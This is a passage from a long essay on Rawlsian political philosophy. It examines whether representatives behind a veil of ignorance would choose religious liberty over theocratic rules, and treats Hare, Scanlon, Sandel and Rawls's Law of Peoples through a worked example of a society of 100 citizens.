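This assumption can change which arrangement averaging favours. Suppose that under a theocracy every citizen suffers a loss r because he can no longer revise his convictions, and the people it burdens suffer a further loss b. Supporters lose r too, even if they would not count it as a loss. The average loss under the theocracy is then (1 − m)b + r, and averaging favours liberty if this is greater than mf, the average loss under liberty. Let m be 0.9, f be 1 and b be 2. If r is zero, the average loss is 0.2 under the theocracy and 0.9 under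 liberty, so averaging favours the theocracy. If r is 0.8, the average loss under the theocracy is 1.0, so averaging favours liberty. Rawls would not average losses in this way, but the result changes only because the calculation includes an interest that 90 per cent of the population may say they don't have.

For a compulsory day of rest, r would be small, because closing the shops does not stop anyone from leaving a faith. It would be larger for the internal rule, which makes it hard to leave the community.

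Green doubts that people value the ability to revise their views as highly as Rawls assumes. He asks his students to think of ways of living they find abominable, then say how much they would pay to keep those options open in case they changed their minds. A devout person might see atheism as one of these. But the example doesn't capture the full value of being able to revise, because someone who would pay nothing to keep a particular alternative open might still pay a lot to avoid being trapped in his present way of life if it went wrong.

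### The charge of circularity

An illiberal believer may object that the original position leads to liberty only because Rawls built that result into it. Rawls assumes that everyone has an interest in being able to revise their beliefs, which the believer never accepted about himself, and then concludes that everyone needs the liberty to do so.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already questioned Rawls's reasoning in a 1973 review. In Rawls's theory, the basic liberties have priority, so the state may limit one only for the sake of other basic liberties. It may not do so for prosperity or an ideal of human excellence, even if the same people would lose the liberty and gain the prosperity. Hart objected that Rawls had not sufficiently explained why the parties would agree to this. If they only want what is best for their clients, it isn't obvious why they would never give up a little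 liberty for a large gain in income.

Rawls accepted that this was a serious gap. He replied that the priority of liberty rests on a conception of the person and not, as Hart had thought, on rational interests alone. He added in a note that he did not intend the original position to be "morally neutral", nor was he trying to derive justice from rational choice as economists understand it. The parties' concern for their clients' good represents only one side of a citizen. Constraints such as the veil represent the other side, the capacity to honour fair terms of cooperation.

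This is a good answer to the charge that Rawls smuggled in his conclusion, because he states the moral premise openly. It also fits his purpose, which he describes in *Justice As Fairness* as resolving a conflict within democratic thought. The tradition he associates with Locke gives more weight to freedom of conscience, property and the rule of law, while the one he associates with Rousseau gives more weight to political liberties. Both already regard citizens as free and equal, but they disagree about what follows. A Catholic integralist who wants the state to submit to the Church belongs to neither tradition.

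However, this answer gives the believer no reason to accept its premise. Green concludes that liberals who want to show their opponents to be mistaken must show that Rawls's description of human nature is more accurate than the alternatives. Rawls would resist this framing, because he offers the conception as a way for citizens to regard one another in politics, not as an ideal for personal life. A man could believe that changing his faith would be apostasy and still agree that the law should treat him as free to change it. But he would have to separate his standing as a citizen from his standing before God, and integralists deny that politics may separate the two.

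A theocrat has more reason to be moved by the argument that a rival theocracy would be worse for him than a liberal state, because it appeals to his own convictions. But it will persuade him only if he agrees to choose principles without relying on the truth of his faith, and he may think no one should agree to that.

### From a general liberty to particular laws

Hart's other main objection was that Rawls had given no satisfactory criterion for specifying the basic liberties and adjusting them to one another. Rawls responded partly by changing his first principle to guarantee citizens a fully adequate scheme of basic liberties instead of the most extensive total system.

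Rawls distinguished restricting a liberty from regulating it. Rules of order in a debate regulate speech, because not everyone can speak at once, but a ban on arguing for a religious doctrine restricts it. Each liberty has a central range that the law has to protect. The parties behind the veil settle only its general form and leave the details to constitution-makers, legislators and judges, who know more about the society.

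That leaves some uncertainty about the general rule, because two laws could close the same shops on the same day each week and still seem different in kind. A law that does this to give workers a rest looks like regulation, while one that makes everyone observe the devout community's holy day because God commands it looks like a restriction of conscience.

Andrew Koppelman argues in *Why Rawls Can't Support Liberal Neutrality* (2017) that the parties specify rights so vaguely that nobody can put liberty of conscience into practice without relying on contestable values, such as the value of religion. He concludes that Rawls's theory constrains later lawmakers far less than supporters of liberal neutrality hope. If he is right, the parties' choice would prevent persecution of the minority faith but would leave legislators to settle much of the argument about the day of rest.

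### Tolerating the intolerant

If the parties choose equal liberty, the 48 will live under principles they reject. In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks how a just society should treat an intolerant sect. He distinguishes whether the sect could complain about being suppressed from whether others may suppress it.

Rawls thinks an intolerant sect could not complain if it were denied equal liberty. A complaint appeals to a principle that both sides accept, and people who would deny equal liberty to others cannot claim it for themselves. An intolerant man might reply that he makes no exception in his own favour, since he thinks that everyone, himself included, should obey God and accept the truth. Rawls agrees that this principle is general but points out that it doesn't settle who may decide what God requires, and the parties in the original position could not agree to give anyone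 that authority. So the man has no complaint under Rawls's principles, though he could still complain under his own, which do not give error the same rights as truth.

Even if an intolerant sect has no right to object to being suppressed, anyone who cares about justice may object, because suppression would deny some citizens equal liberty. Rawls would allow tolerant citizens to restrict the sect only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. While the constitution is secure, the sect's members keep the same liberties as everyone else.

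The evidence of danger has to be of a kind that everyone can assess. Rawls contrasts Thomas Aquinas with Locke and Rousseau. Aquinas defended the death penalty for heretics because he thought corrupting the faith, which gives life to the soul, was worse than counterfeiting money. Locke and Rousseau would not tolerate certain groups because they thought those groups endangered public order. Experience could show that Locke and Rousseau were wrong about the danger, but it could not test Aquinas's premise about the soul.

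Rawls also hopes that a small intolerant sect may gradually become tolerant, because people tend to grow loyal to a just constitution that protects their liberties. But he admits that a sect might start out too strong, or grow too quickly, for this to happen. He calls that a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve.

The 48 are a harder case than a small sect because they are almost half the population. Under Rawls's principles, they could keep their holy day, preach, and run their community under its own discipline as long as members were really free to leave. They could not use the law to make everyone else keep the day or to punish people for leaving the faith. If three more people came to support the general rule, its supporters would be a majority. Rawls's constitution would still forbid the rule, but the constitution might not last unless some of those 51 valued it for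 its own sake.

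## May a representative accept restrictions he would reject for himself?

Suppose the devout community asks one of the 30 individualists to represent it, because he is the best negotiator in the society. He would never accept a compulsory day of rest for himself, or a penalty for leaving a faith. He agrees to argue from the community's convictions as its spokesperson. But when the negotiations end, he will also have to sign for its 60 members, and his signature could bring both rules into force.

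Few people would object if the representative argued the community's case, since the assembly can listen and still reject the rules. Whether he may sign rules he would reject for himself is a harder question.

### The argument from role

The case for letting a representative accept such restrictions is that if he vetoes whatever he personally dislikes, he replaces the values of the people he represents with his own. If an individualist did this while representing the devout community, the community would go unrepresented while the individualists had two representatives.

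People often help others take on obligations they would hate to have themselves. A solicitor who loves money can draw up the papers for a novice nun to give away her property before she takes a vow of poverty. If he refused because he would not want to be poor, he would be imposing his own preferences on her.

Liberals need this argument too, because a devout man might represent the individualists. He would not choose to live under a constitution that stops believers from enforcing God's law. If he could agree only to terms he would choose for himself, the individualists would never get the liberties they sent him to secure.

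In *The difficulty of tolerance*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon writes that tolerant people owe a hearing to their opponents as fellow citizens, not to their opponents' point of view. The 48 supporters of the rules can therefore demand that someone be free to put their case, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to vote for it.

### The argument from responsibility

The case against signing is that agreeing to a restriction helps to impose it. If the general rule passes by 60 to 40, a shopkeeper of the minority faith will have to close because this representative voted for it. The representative can't justify this to the shopkeeper by citing his job, because the shopkeeper didn't give it to him. Any permission his role gives him comes from the 48 who appointed him, and if they have no right to close the shop, they can't give him one.

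A defence lawyer may argue for a client he believes to be guilty, because a prosecutor argues the other side and a jury decides. This is a good defence of advocacy, but it doesn't cover a representative who casts 60 of 100 votes, because he decides the outcome as well as arguing for it.

He might also say that the community would have found someone else to sign. That may be true, and it could be a reason to stay on if he can get a lighter penalty or an exemption for the minority faith. But it would not excuse him for signing the rules as drafted.

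The argument from role seems to assume that a representative must either sign or block the agreement. He could also resign and let the community appoint someone who is willing to sign, in which case his values would not replace anyone's. But a small community may have nobody else who can negotiate, and a replacement who arrives on the last day may lose concessions already won. It would be better for him to say, before he takes the job, which restrictions he won't agree to.

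### Members, dissenters and outsiders

Both arguments depend on who has to live with the restriction.

| Who bears it | Internal rule: a penalty for leaving | General rule: observance for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The 48 supporters | They accept it, and would pay only if they later wanted to leave | They accept it, and would keep the observance anyway |
| The 12 dissenters | They reject it, and are the most likely to pay | They reject it, and could not escape it by leaving the community |
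| The 40 outsiders | It does not apply to them | It applies to them, although they did not appoint this representative |

The argument from role is most convincing for the 48 and the internal rule, because they want the discipline and have asked the representative to agree to it. But a supporter faces the penalty only after he has changed his mind and is no longer content to stay, so the representative would be relying on the man's present agreement to bind him when he no longer agrees. Ordinary contracts do this too, though there is more reason to hesitate before binding someone's future beliefs than his future rent.

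The 12 are also the representative's clients. If he signs the internal rule, he helps to penalise people he is supposed to speak for, and he overrides their values as surely as a veto would override those of the 48. The supporters may answer that a community cannot keep its character if it has to accommodate people who reject its beliefs. Scanlon accepts a version of this argument, since he thinks a church may, after due deliberation, deny the sacraments to people who clearly lack the beliefs that give the sacraments their meaning. But this is a reason to let unbelievers leave, and a penalty for leaving discourages them from doing so.

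The internal rule costs outsiders nothing directly, although if public courts collect the penalty, outsiders help to enforce it.

The acceptance of the 48 does less to support the general rule. They would keep the holy day without a law, so a vow or a church rule would be enough to bind them. For them, the law adds only the satisfaction of seeing the whole society obey God and a requirement that their competitors close too. That requirement would benefit a devout shopkeeper who fears losing a day's takings, but the benefit comes from restricting other people.

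For the 12, the general rule is worse than the internal rule in one way, because a dissenter who paid the penalty and left the community would still have to keep its holy day.

The 40 outsiders have not authorised this representative, so he cannot justify the general rule to them by appealing to his role. He would need a justification that does not depend on his appointment. The argument from role therefore justifies, at most, restrictions on members who accept them.

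### Sharing the restriction

A rule that a representative may agree only to restrictions he would accept for himself might seem a sensible safeguard. It would at least stop him from trading away other people's freedom while keeping his own.

But a representative's willingness to share a restriction does not give him the authority to accept it for others. In his Atlanta speech, Booker T. Washington said that the wisest Black Americans regarded agitation for social equality as "the extremest folly", and he promised white southerners the patient help of his race. Salkin lists conceding too much and committing people to too much among the dangers of informal representation. Washington belonged to the group whose claims he was conceding and would have to live with the results, but that did not give him the authority to concede those claims for Du Bois, who had not agreed to it.

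The English philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory of ethics on a more careful version of the safeguard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains, he held that to say what someone ought to do is to prescribe it for every situation of the same kind, whoever is in it. In his example, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, in a country where creditors may have debtors imprisoned. B can decide to have A imprisoned. But if B says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which C should have him imprisoned too, which he is unlikely to want. Hare thought the argument would still work if B had no debts, because B would have to accept prison for himself in the imagined case where he was in A's position.

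Asking whether a representative would accept a restriction himself exposes people who make exceptions for themselves. Suppose someone defends a mandatory holy day by saying that any faith with enough votes may impose its own. He must then accept that a rival faith could make him keep the wrong day, which he will probably refuse to do. But if he says that everyone should keep the day God chose, he can easily apply the principle to himself. He can even say that if he had been born into the minority faith, he would have wanted the law to correct him.

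### Hare's fanatic

Hare recognised that some people would accept terrible treatment under their own principles. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) describes the standard case, a Nazi so committed to his cause that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be Jewish. The Nazi may be entirely sincere, but his willingness to die under his principle does not remove any of the objections that the people he would kill have to it.

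In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare distinguished ideals from interests and asked what a liberal could say to people who trample on the interests of others in pursuit of an ideal. In the book, he allowed that a fanatic could escape the argument, provided he really was willing to disregard his own interests for the sake of the ideal.

He later tried to close this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the new argument to a paper of 1972 and finds its clearest statement in *Moral Thinking* (1981). It has roughly four steps:

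1. A person who makes a moral judgment prescribes for every position in the situation, including those he does not occupy.
2. To suppose that he occupies another position is to give the preferences of the person in it the weight he would give his own.
3. He can therefore rationally accept only a principle that gives equal consideration to everyone's preferences, according to how strong and how widespread they are.
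4. An ideal counts as one more preference. Letting one's own ideal override stronger or more common preferences is a kind of egoism.

A Nazi who thinks this through would have to feel the victims' desire to live as if it were his own, many times over, and still find his ideal stronger. Hare thought such a person was possible but very unlikely. The more likely fanatic is imprudent, because he does not give proper weight to the interests he would have in the victims' place.

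This answer replaces the original safeguard with a calculation of whether the restriction satisfies more preference than it frustrates. What the representative would tolerate no longer matters. A lone fanatic's preferences will be outweighed, but those of a large or fervent group may prevail. In the earlier example where averaging favoured the general rule, Hare's method would favour it too, if the units of loss measure frustrated preferences. Hare was inclined to count all preferences, including those about how other people live, so he could not easily exclude the supporters' wish to see everyone keep the day.

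Critics have also doubted Hare's claim that the argument follows from the logic of moral language. They found it implausible that anyone who uses the word "ought" is already committed to maximising the satisfaction of preferences. Another difficulty is what it means to suppose that one is somebody else. Hare held that "I might be Napoleon" could be true, and even considered what it would be to be a stove or a mountain. The philosopher Zeno Vendler accepted that "I" may work as a bare pointer in language, but warned against concluding that there is a bare self that could take on any role.

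If supposing that I am Napoleon means fully adopting his wishes, I can never prescribe his defeat, because he did not want to lose. Hare therefore needed a weaker requirement that gives Napoleon's wishes some weight, but no more than anyone else's. It isn't clear how the meanings of "ought" and "I" could establish exactly that.

Rawls makes a deeper objection, although he aimed it at the argument for average utility and not at Hare. In section 28 of *A Theory of Justice*, he says that someone equally ready to take on anybody's ends is a "bare-person", with no settled character or aims to protect. Rawls thinks people have fundamental aims by which they judge what kind of life they could accept. A believer would say much the same, since he does not regard God's command as just a strong preference of his and will not agree to weigh it as one.

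Hare also accepted that people can avoid the argument by declining to make moral judgments. So the argument doesn't help the minority faith if the representative votes for the rule without defending it on moral grounds.

### Choosing for someone by his own aims

The Nazi's sincerity does not justify his principle, so a person's willingness to accept a restriction for himself is not sufficient to justify imposing it on others. It isn't necessary either. Suppose an atheist becomes the guardian of an unconscious man who has kept his faith's dietary laws all his life. The guardian would find those laws pointless and irritating, but he should still make sure the hospital follows them.

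In section 39 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that the parties in the original position would accept some paternalism. They know that they might be children, or be unable to manage their own affairs because of injury or illness. They therefore agree to principles that say when others may act for them and override their present wishes. A guardian should follow the person's own settled preferences and interests, as long as these are not irrational. If he does not know them, he should rely on primary goods. The less he knows about the person, the more closely his position resembles that of a party behind the veil of ignorance.

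The parties may also agree to penalties that give them a motive to avoid their own foolish actions. A supporter of the internal rule might say that the community is doing this, because its members know they may be tempted to leave and the penalty will help them keep to the life they really want. He might add that people who come back are usually grateful.

Rawls blocks this defence in two ways. He allows intervention only when a person's reason and will are evidently failing or absent, and an adult who has thought carefully about his faith and decided to leave shows no such failure. He also denies that later gratitude is enough to justify intervention. He imagines a psychological process that would convert two people to each other's religious or philosophical beliefs against their wishes, after which both would sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls says we still may not use it, because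 paternalistic principles protect people from their own irrationality and do not license attacks on their convictions.

Like the atheist guardian, a representative may agree to fasts, dress codes or tithes for members whose settled aims include them, whatever he thinks of these practices himself. But the guardian is a poor model for agreeing to a penalty for leaving. A member who faces that penalty has changed his aims, so the representative would be using the member's old convictions against his new ones.

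### Could anyone reasonably reject it?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed a different test. Roughly, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. This shifts attention from the person who accepts a restriction to the people who must live with it. A Nazi's willingness to die for his principle is irrelevant if his victims can reasonably reject it.

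Scanlon compares objections one person at a time and does not add them up, so 48 mild disappointments cannot together outweigh one severe burden. A member of the minority faith, who may have to break his own religious duty, can therefore reject the general rule if his burden is clearly heavier than a frustrated supporter's.

Scanlon acknowledges the supporter's loss. He says religion has no personal importance for him, but that he would be very unhappy if almost everyone around him became deeply religious, even if the law still protected his right not to be. He also doesn't want nude bathing to become so normal that people stare at him for wearing a swimsuit. He thinks everyone has a legitimate interest in how their society's customs develop, but he objects to restricting other people's personal lives to control that development.

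A devout critic could say that this understates his complaint. He worries about a society that disobeys God more than about people staring at him. In Scanlon's theory, a person can object only on his own behalf or on behalf of someone in his position. An offence against God is therefore not by itself a reason to reject a principle, and neither is the value of preserving a tradition, apart from its effects on people's lives. The test thus leaves out what a non-individualist thinks matters most.

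Much also depends on the word "reasonably", as it does in Rawls's later test of political legitimacy. *reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* quotes his requirement that all citizens, "as free and equal", may reasonably be expected to endorse the essentials of the constitution. An integralist will refuse to judge the constitution solely as a free and equal citizen.

Still, Scanlon's approach leaves a representative more room than a simple ban on religious laws would. He notes that Britain has an established church and pays for denominational schools, and he does not regard every such system as intolerant. He also admits to partisan motives for wanting "In God We Trust" off American coins. He recommends a spirit of accommodation, which means looking for a system of rights that others could also be asked to accept.

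A representative who followed this advice might reject the general rule and instead propose that the state close its own offices on the devout community's holy day, give every worker a right to one day off a week, and let members of the minority faith choose a different day. Some individualists would complain, but it is hard to see how any reasonable objection of theirs could be as serious as the minority's objection to the original rule.

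As for the internal rule, someone who leaves the community could hardly object to losing its sacraments, since he no longer believes in them. He has a much better objection to losing things he values whatever he believes, such as his home or job.

### Could they keep the agreement?

Rawls also tests agreements by what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties choose principles for good, and everyone will have to live by them. They must therefore not agree to anything that the people they represent could not keep to in good faith, even if things turn out badly for those people. Rawls points out that this rules out some otherwise rational choices, because someone who makes an agreement has to be prepared to honour it if he loses, whereas a gambler can take a risk while planning to get out of it.

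According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties must choose principles that people could willingly endorse, not just grudgingly obey. Rawls uses this requirement against utilitarianism, which may require people with poor prospects to accept even worse ones so that others can have more. He doubts that anyone could honestly promise to accept this.

The test helps a representative because it makes his own tastes irrelevant. He asks whether the people who will live under the terms could keep them. The general rule seems to do badly on this test. A member of the minority faith whose religion requires him to work on the day of rest could not sincerely promise to obey the rule. The 12 dissenters could probably obey it, but not willingly.

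The 48 may not be able to keep a liberal agreement in good faith either. A man who believes that a society sins by tolerating public disobedience to God can't wholeheartedly promise to uphold a constitution that protects such disobedience. According to the encyclopedia, a conception of justice will be unstable if it requires many reasonable people to change their religious convictions to satisfy a majority's beliefs. That is an argument against theocracy, but 48 people in a society of 100 are also many, and they may feel that a liberal constitution requires the same of them for the sake of the other 52.

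Rawls admits that any principle may require large sacrifices from some people. He says those who benefited from clearly unjust institutions may find it hard to accept change, but will know they could not have kept their position. This is little comfort to a community that expects to win a majority soon. He also says if every available principle carried similar risks, the parties would have to set the strains of commitment aside. So the argument for liberty works only if liberty strains people less than the alternatives do.

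It probably does, because most people find it harder to violate their own duties than to watch others neglect theirs, and the general rule may require the minority believer to violate his. But this reason is weaker for a believer who thinks he has a duty to stop others' neglect.

Another reply is that the test applies only to reasonable citizens, who already want to cooperate with others on fair terms. That may save the theory, but it doesn't help the negotiator, who has to sign for the 48 as they are. If he knows they will obey a liberal constitution only until they have the votes to change it, promising their lasting support would be dishonest. He could still sign a truce on their behalf and say openly that it is one.

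Scanlon thinks that even people like the 48 have a reason to want more than a truce, because of their relation to their children. A man's children are full members of his society, but he can't be sure they will want the same kind of society as he does. If he thinks that people who disagree with him have less right to shape it, he has to think the same of his children if they come to disagree. Some of the 12 dissenters may well be sons and daughters of the 48. This argument should persuade a parent who wants his child to have a full place in society whatever the child believes, but probably not one who hopes that the law will frighten his child back to the faith.

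### When the representative does not know whom he acts for

So far the negotiator has known that he acts for the devout community. Suppose instead that he has to choose terms for one of its members, without knowing which. There is a one in five chance that his client is among the 12 dissenters. He could still agree to a demanding common life for members who want it, but he would have to think harder about the penalty for leaving, because his client might want to leave.

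If the representative doesn't know his client's group either, the outsiders become possible clients too. If his client is drawn at random from the 100, there is a 12 per cent chance that the client is a member who rejects the internal rule, and a 52 per cent chance that the client opposes the general rule. Rawls's parties do not know these figures, but they know they could be acting for anyone.

This changes both of the original arguments. The representative can no longer justify signing by appealing to the convictions of the people who sent him, because he doesn't know what they are. He also can't treat the people who bear the restriction as someone else's responsibility, because the shopkeeper who got no answer from the devout community's negotiator may be the person he is supposed to protect.

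Knowing something about the client's temperament would not help the representative much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls's defenders hold that even a representative who knows his client enjoys taking risks should not gamble with the client's liberties, because a gambler born into a repressive society might never get the chance to gamble. The same seems true of a client who likes strict discipline. He might be born into a community whose discipline serves a faith he thinks is false. Under equal liberty, he could leave and look for a strict community that shares his own faith.

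## Do fair principles change when communities are represented instead of individuals?

Freedom to leave one community and look for another is of little use if the other no longer exists. Equal liberty protects a person's freedom to look for the way of life he wants, but whether he finds it depends on what many other people do. Some of Rawls's early critics thought this made his principles unfair to people who value a shared way of life, although the principles favour no religion or custom by name.

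### Goods that nobody can have alone

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1973 that the list of primary goods biases the parties towards individualism. Liberties and income are much more useful to someone who can carry out his plans more or less by himself than to someone whose idea of a good life depends on how the members of a society live together.

Adina Schwartz made a related objection in the same year, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). She considered a person who discovers, once the veil is lifted, that she is a socialist. This person's representative had assumed that she would want more wealth rather than less, and so helped set up a society built on that preference. The socialist finds such a society unacceptable.

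In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that nobody has to accept a larger share than he wants. This doesn't answer Schwartz's point, because her socialist can give away her own money but can't make her neighbours care less about theirs. A better answer is that the principles allow many different arrangements. Rawls thought a just society could have a socialist economy, and that its citizens could form religious orders or communes. He accepted that some ways of life would die out even in a just society, but denied that this alone made the society unfair, since no society has room for every way of life.

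A language is a good test of this answer. Suppose the 60 members of the devout community share a language that nobody else speaks, while the rest of the society uses one more useful for finding work. Each member who keeps up the community's language loses 1 unit in missed opportunities. Every member gains 3 units if the language survives, but it will survive only if at least 45 people keep it up.

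If all 60 members keep up the language, each ends up 2 units better off than if it dies. But a member who expects 45 or more others to keep it up does better by dropping it, because he gets the 3 units without the burden. So does a member who expects 43 or fewer, because he would bear the burden and the language would die anyway. His choice makes a difference only if exactly 44 others keep it up. The language could therefore die even though all 60 would have preferred to save it together.

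More income or wider liberties for each member would not change these comparisons. The members need a way to commit themselves jointly, and Rawls's principles allow several. They could found schools and charge dues. *A Theory of Justice* also describes a special representative body that could fund public goods beyond what justice requires, as long as the people who would pay for them agree almost unanimously.

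Now suppose the 12 dissenters don't care about the language. The other 48 are still enough to save it. If it needed 50 speakers, the 48 could pay two dissenters slightly more than 1 unit each to keep speaking it, and would still gain a great deal. But if the dissenters refused any payment, perhaps because they wanted their children to grow up outside the community, only compulsion would save the language.

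A representative who might be acting for one of the dissenters could not agree to compulsory schooling in the language, but one acting for the community itself would have a reason to demand it. Nagel's objection is therefore strongest when a shared good needs more people to maintain it than are willing to do so. A non-individualist would add that the calculation was wrong from the start, because it counts the language only as a benefit to its present speakers and leaves out what they owe to those who handed it down.

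### Attachments that make up a person

In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel objected that Rawls pictures the person whom the party represents as a self that stands apart from its aims and chooses among them. In Sandel's view, some attachments, such as those to a family, a people or a faith, partly make up who a person is. People discover these attachments by reflecting on their lives, and can't set them aside to choose principles because too little of the person would be left to do the choosing. Etzioni (1990) describes a similar communitarian view, that people find a common good as members of a moral order rather than choosing their own good.

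A speaker of the old language might say that he belonged to it before he had any plans for his life. On Sandel's view, a representative who doesn't know this is missing part of who his client is, not just one of the client's preferences.

Rawls replied that the original position does not depend on any theory of the self. In *Justice As Fairness*, he compares reasoning as one of the parties to playing a role, which a player can do without believing he is the character. He accepts that people may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from certain convictions and loyalties, but his claim is only about their standing as citizens. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle, his deepest aims changed, but a just legal system would have treated him as the same man, with the same rights and property.

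This was partly a change in Rawls's position. A set of reference entries that opens with *Charles Beitz* describes how Rawls moved from "persons" to "citizens" after he realized that some religious and conservative members of a democracy could not accept his earlier description of them as people who prioritize their freedom to revise their ends.

The reply answers the charge that Rawls has a false theory of the self, but it does not answer the practical complaint. The law protects Paul's rights when he leaves his old community, while the community has no right to keep him. But Sandel's claim doesn't establish that the community should have that right. A woman may be unable to imagine herself without her language and still think that nobody should force her neighbour to speak it. Even if membership is part of who she is, the community's leaders don't necessarily speak for her.

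### Representing peoples

Rawls eventually designed an original position in which the parties represent whole communities. He uses it in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) to ask what principles should govern relations between societies. He calls these societies "peoples" rather than "states" because states have traditionally claimed the right to go to war for their own advantage and to treat their inhabitants as they like. A people claims neither right. It wants to protect its territory, independence and culture, and it wants other peoples to respect it as an equal.

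The procedure has three stages:

1. Representatives of individual citizens choose principles for a single liberal society, as in Rawls's earlier work.
2. Representatives of liberal peoples choose principles for relations between peoples. They do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its resources or its relative strength.
3. Representatives of what Rawls calls decent hierarchical peoples, which are not liberal, meet in an original position of their own and accept the same principles.

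At the second stage, the parties agree that peoples are free, independent and equal. Peoples must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and observe limits on how they fight. They must honour human rights and help societies whose circumstances prevent them from establishing just or decent institutions. The parties reject utilitarianism because no people would agree to suffer hardship whenever other peoples gained more than it lost.

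In the domestic case, the parties compare rival theories of justice. In the international case, they start from familiar principles of international law, see no reason to depart from them, and debate only how to interpret them. The veil of ignorance also has less to hide. Rawls argues that a liberal people has no religion or conception of the good of its own, because only its citizens and their associations have those.

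A decent hierarchical people may well have an official religion, but Rawls thinks its representatives would accept the same principles. Such a people does not wage aggressive war. It wants security, trade and help in times of need, and it already protects human rights at home. Its members therefore have reason to regard the principles as fair.

Individual members of a decent hierarchical people never have their own representatives in this procedure. Rawls says that using an original position to choose a society's domestic principles is a liberal idea that does not apply to decent hierarchical societies. Within limits, these societies follow their own traditions in how they treat their members.

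Kreide (2002), in *Book Review*, doubts that the second and third stages are separate. If liberal peoples were choosing only for themselves, she argues, they would probably want political rights, stronger protection for free speech and perhaps a version of Rawls's economic principle that applied across borders. They would settle for less only if they already had the hierarchical peoples in mind, in which case a single stage would be enough. Her suspicion seems justified. The principle that peoples must honour human rights has little content until someone lists the rights, and Rawls gives his list when he explains what makes a hierarchical society decent. Decent peoples' acceptance of the principles at the third stage therefore gives those principles only weak independent support.

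### Decent peoples and how they consult their members

Rawls sets two conditions for a society to count as decent. First, it must not have aggressive aims, and it must respect other societies' independence even if it hopes to spread its faith. Second, its legal system must meet three requirements. The law must secure human rights for everyone. It must impose genuine moral duties on people in the territory, so that they do not experience it merely as commands backed by force. Judges and officials must sincerely and not unreasonably believe that a conception of the common good guides the law, and be willing to defend the law in public on that basis.

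A decent hierarchical people must also have what Rawls calls a decent consultation hierarchy. Everyone belongs to a group, such as an estate, a corporation or an association, and each group has a body that represents it. The body must include some of the group's members who share its fundamental interests. The rulers must consult every group and weigh what each body says, but they make the final decision.

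People can express dissent at some point in the process, often when their group selects its representatives. Officials must take a group's dissent seriously and reply conscientiously. They may not dismiss dissenters as incompetent, and dissenters who are still dissatisfied may protest again if they explain why. If such an arrangement has ignored or abused some members, as it may have done with women, Rawls suggests drawing a majority of the relevant body from the people whose rights were violated.

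Rawls takes a possible argument for consulting groups from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. On this argument, when each citizen has one vote, people tend to vote on their private economic concerns and the bonds of community weaken, but when they take part as members of an estate or association, they consider the wider interests of political life. Hegel complained that direct elections in Württemberg would treat citizens as "isolated atoms".

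This is partly a prediction about behaviour, and it could easily be wrong. A body that speaks for merchants may pursue their profits as single-mindedly as a voter would pursue his own. Hegel's position on the actual dispute was also more complicated than the argument suggests, since, as Rawls notes, he sided with the king's liberal constitution against the conservative estates.

Dissent also has to stay within the society's basic idea of the common good. *Being Liberal Abroad* (Jenkins, 2005), a defence of Rawls, compares a women's group in such a society to a real American organisation that argues for women's equality from Islamic principles. A woman who rejects those principles has no comparable way to argue. Jenkins concludes that her only option is to emigrate, which is why Rawls thinks it essential that the society allow emigration and help people who want to leave.

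### Kazanistan

Rawls invents a country, Kazanistan, to show that a people of this kind is possible. Kazanistan does not separate religion from the state. Islam is the favoured religion, and only Muslims may hold the highest political and judicial offices or influence the government's main decisions. Followers of other religions may worship without fear, and the government encourages them to maintain their own cultural life. Non-Muslims can serve in the senior ranks of the army. The country's theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral duty, and its rulers have not sought an empire.

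Kazanistan also changes. In the assemblies of its consultation hierarchy, the groups' representatives can object to government policy, and officials have to answer. In Rawls's story, dissent has led to important reforms in women's rights, after judges agreed that the existing rules did not fit the society's own idea of the common good.

Rawls does not think Kazanistan is perfectly just, and he doesn't claim that any such country exists. He cites the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians as a partial precedent. Kazanistan shows that his conditions are consistent with one another, but not that rulers with this much power would keep to them. Rawls admits that his account assumes these rulers do not let wealth or power corrupt them.

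### Which liberties remain

Every decent people must secure certain human rights, but these are fewer than the liberties the parties choose for citizens of a liberal society. Rawls lists a right to life, including security and the means of subsistence, and freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation. His list also includes personal property, equal treatment of similar cases under the law, and a sufficient measure of liberty of conscience.

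| Matter | When parties represent individual citizens | What a decent hierarchical people must secure |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Equal liberty of conscience | Freedom to practise without persecution, though some faiths may have privileges |
| High office | Open to everyone | May be open only to members of the official faith |
| Political voice | Equal political liberties | Consultation through groups |
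| Economic position | Fair equality of opportunity, and inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged | Subsistence and personal property |

Rawls counts Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as human rights proper, subject to questions of interpretation. That leaves out the next articles, which cover free expression, assembly and association, and taking part in government. Article 18 includes the freedom to change one's religion, so much may depend on how it is interpreted.

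Suppose the society of 100 became a decent hierarchical people, with the devout community's faith as its official religion. The general rule, which makes everyone keep the day of rest, would no longer be ruled out, because Rawls lets an official religion control policy on some important matters. But if the minority faith required its members to work on that day, the rule would seem to deny them the conditions for practising their religion, so they would need an exemption. Whether the internal rule was acceptable would depend on its penalty. Taking away people's homes for leaving a faith is hard to reconcile with a sufficient measure of liberty of conscience. Rawls does explicitly accept barring people from high office because of their religion, as happens to non-Muslims in Kazanistan.

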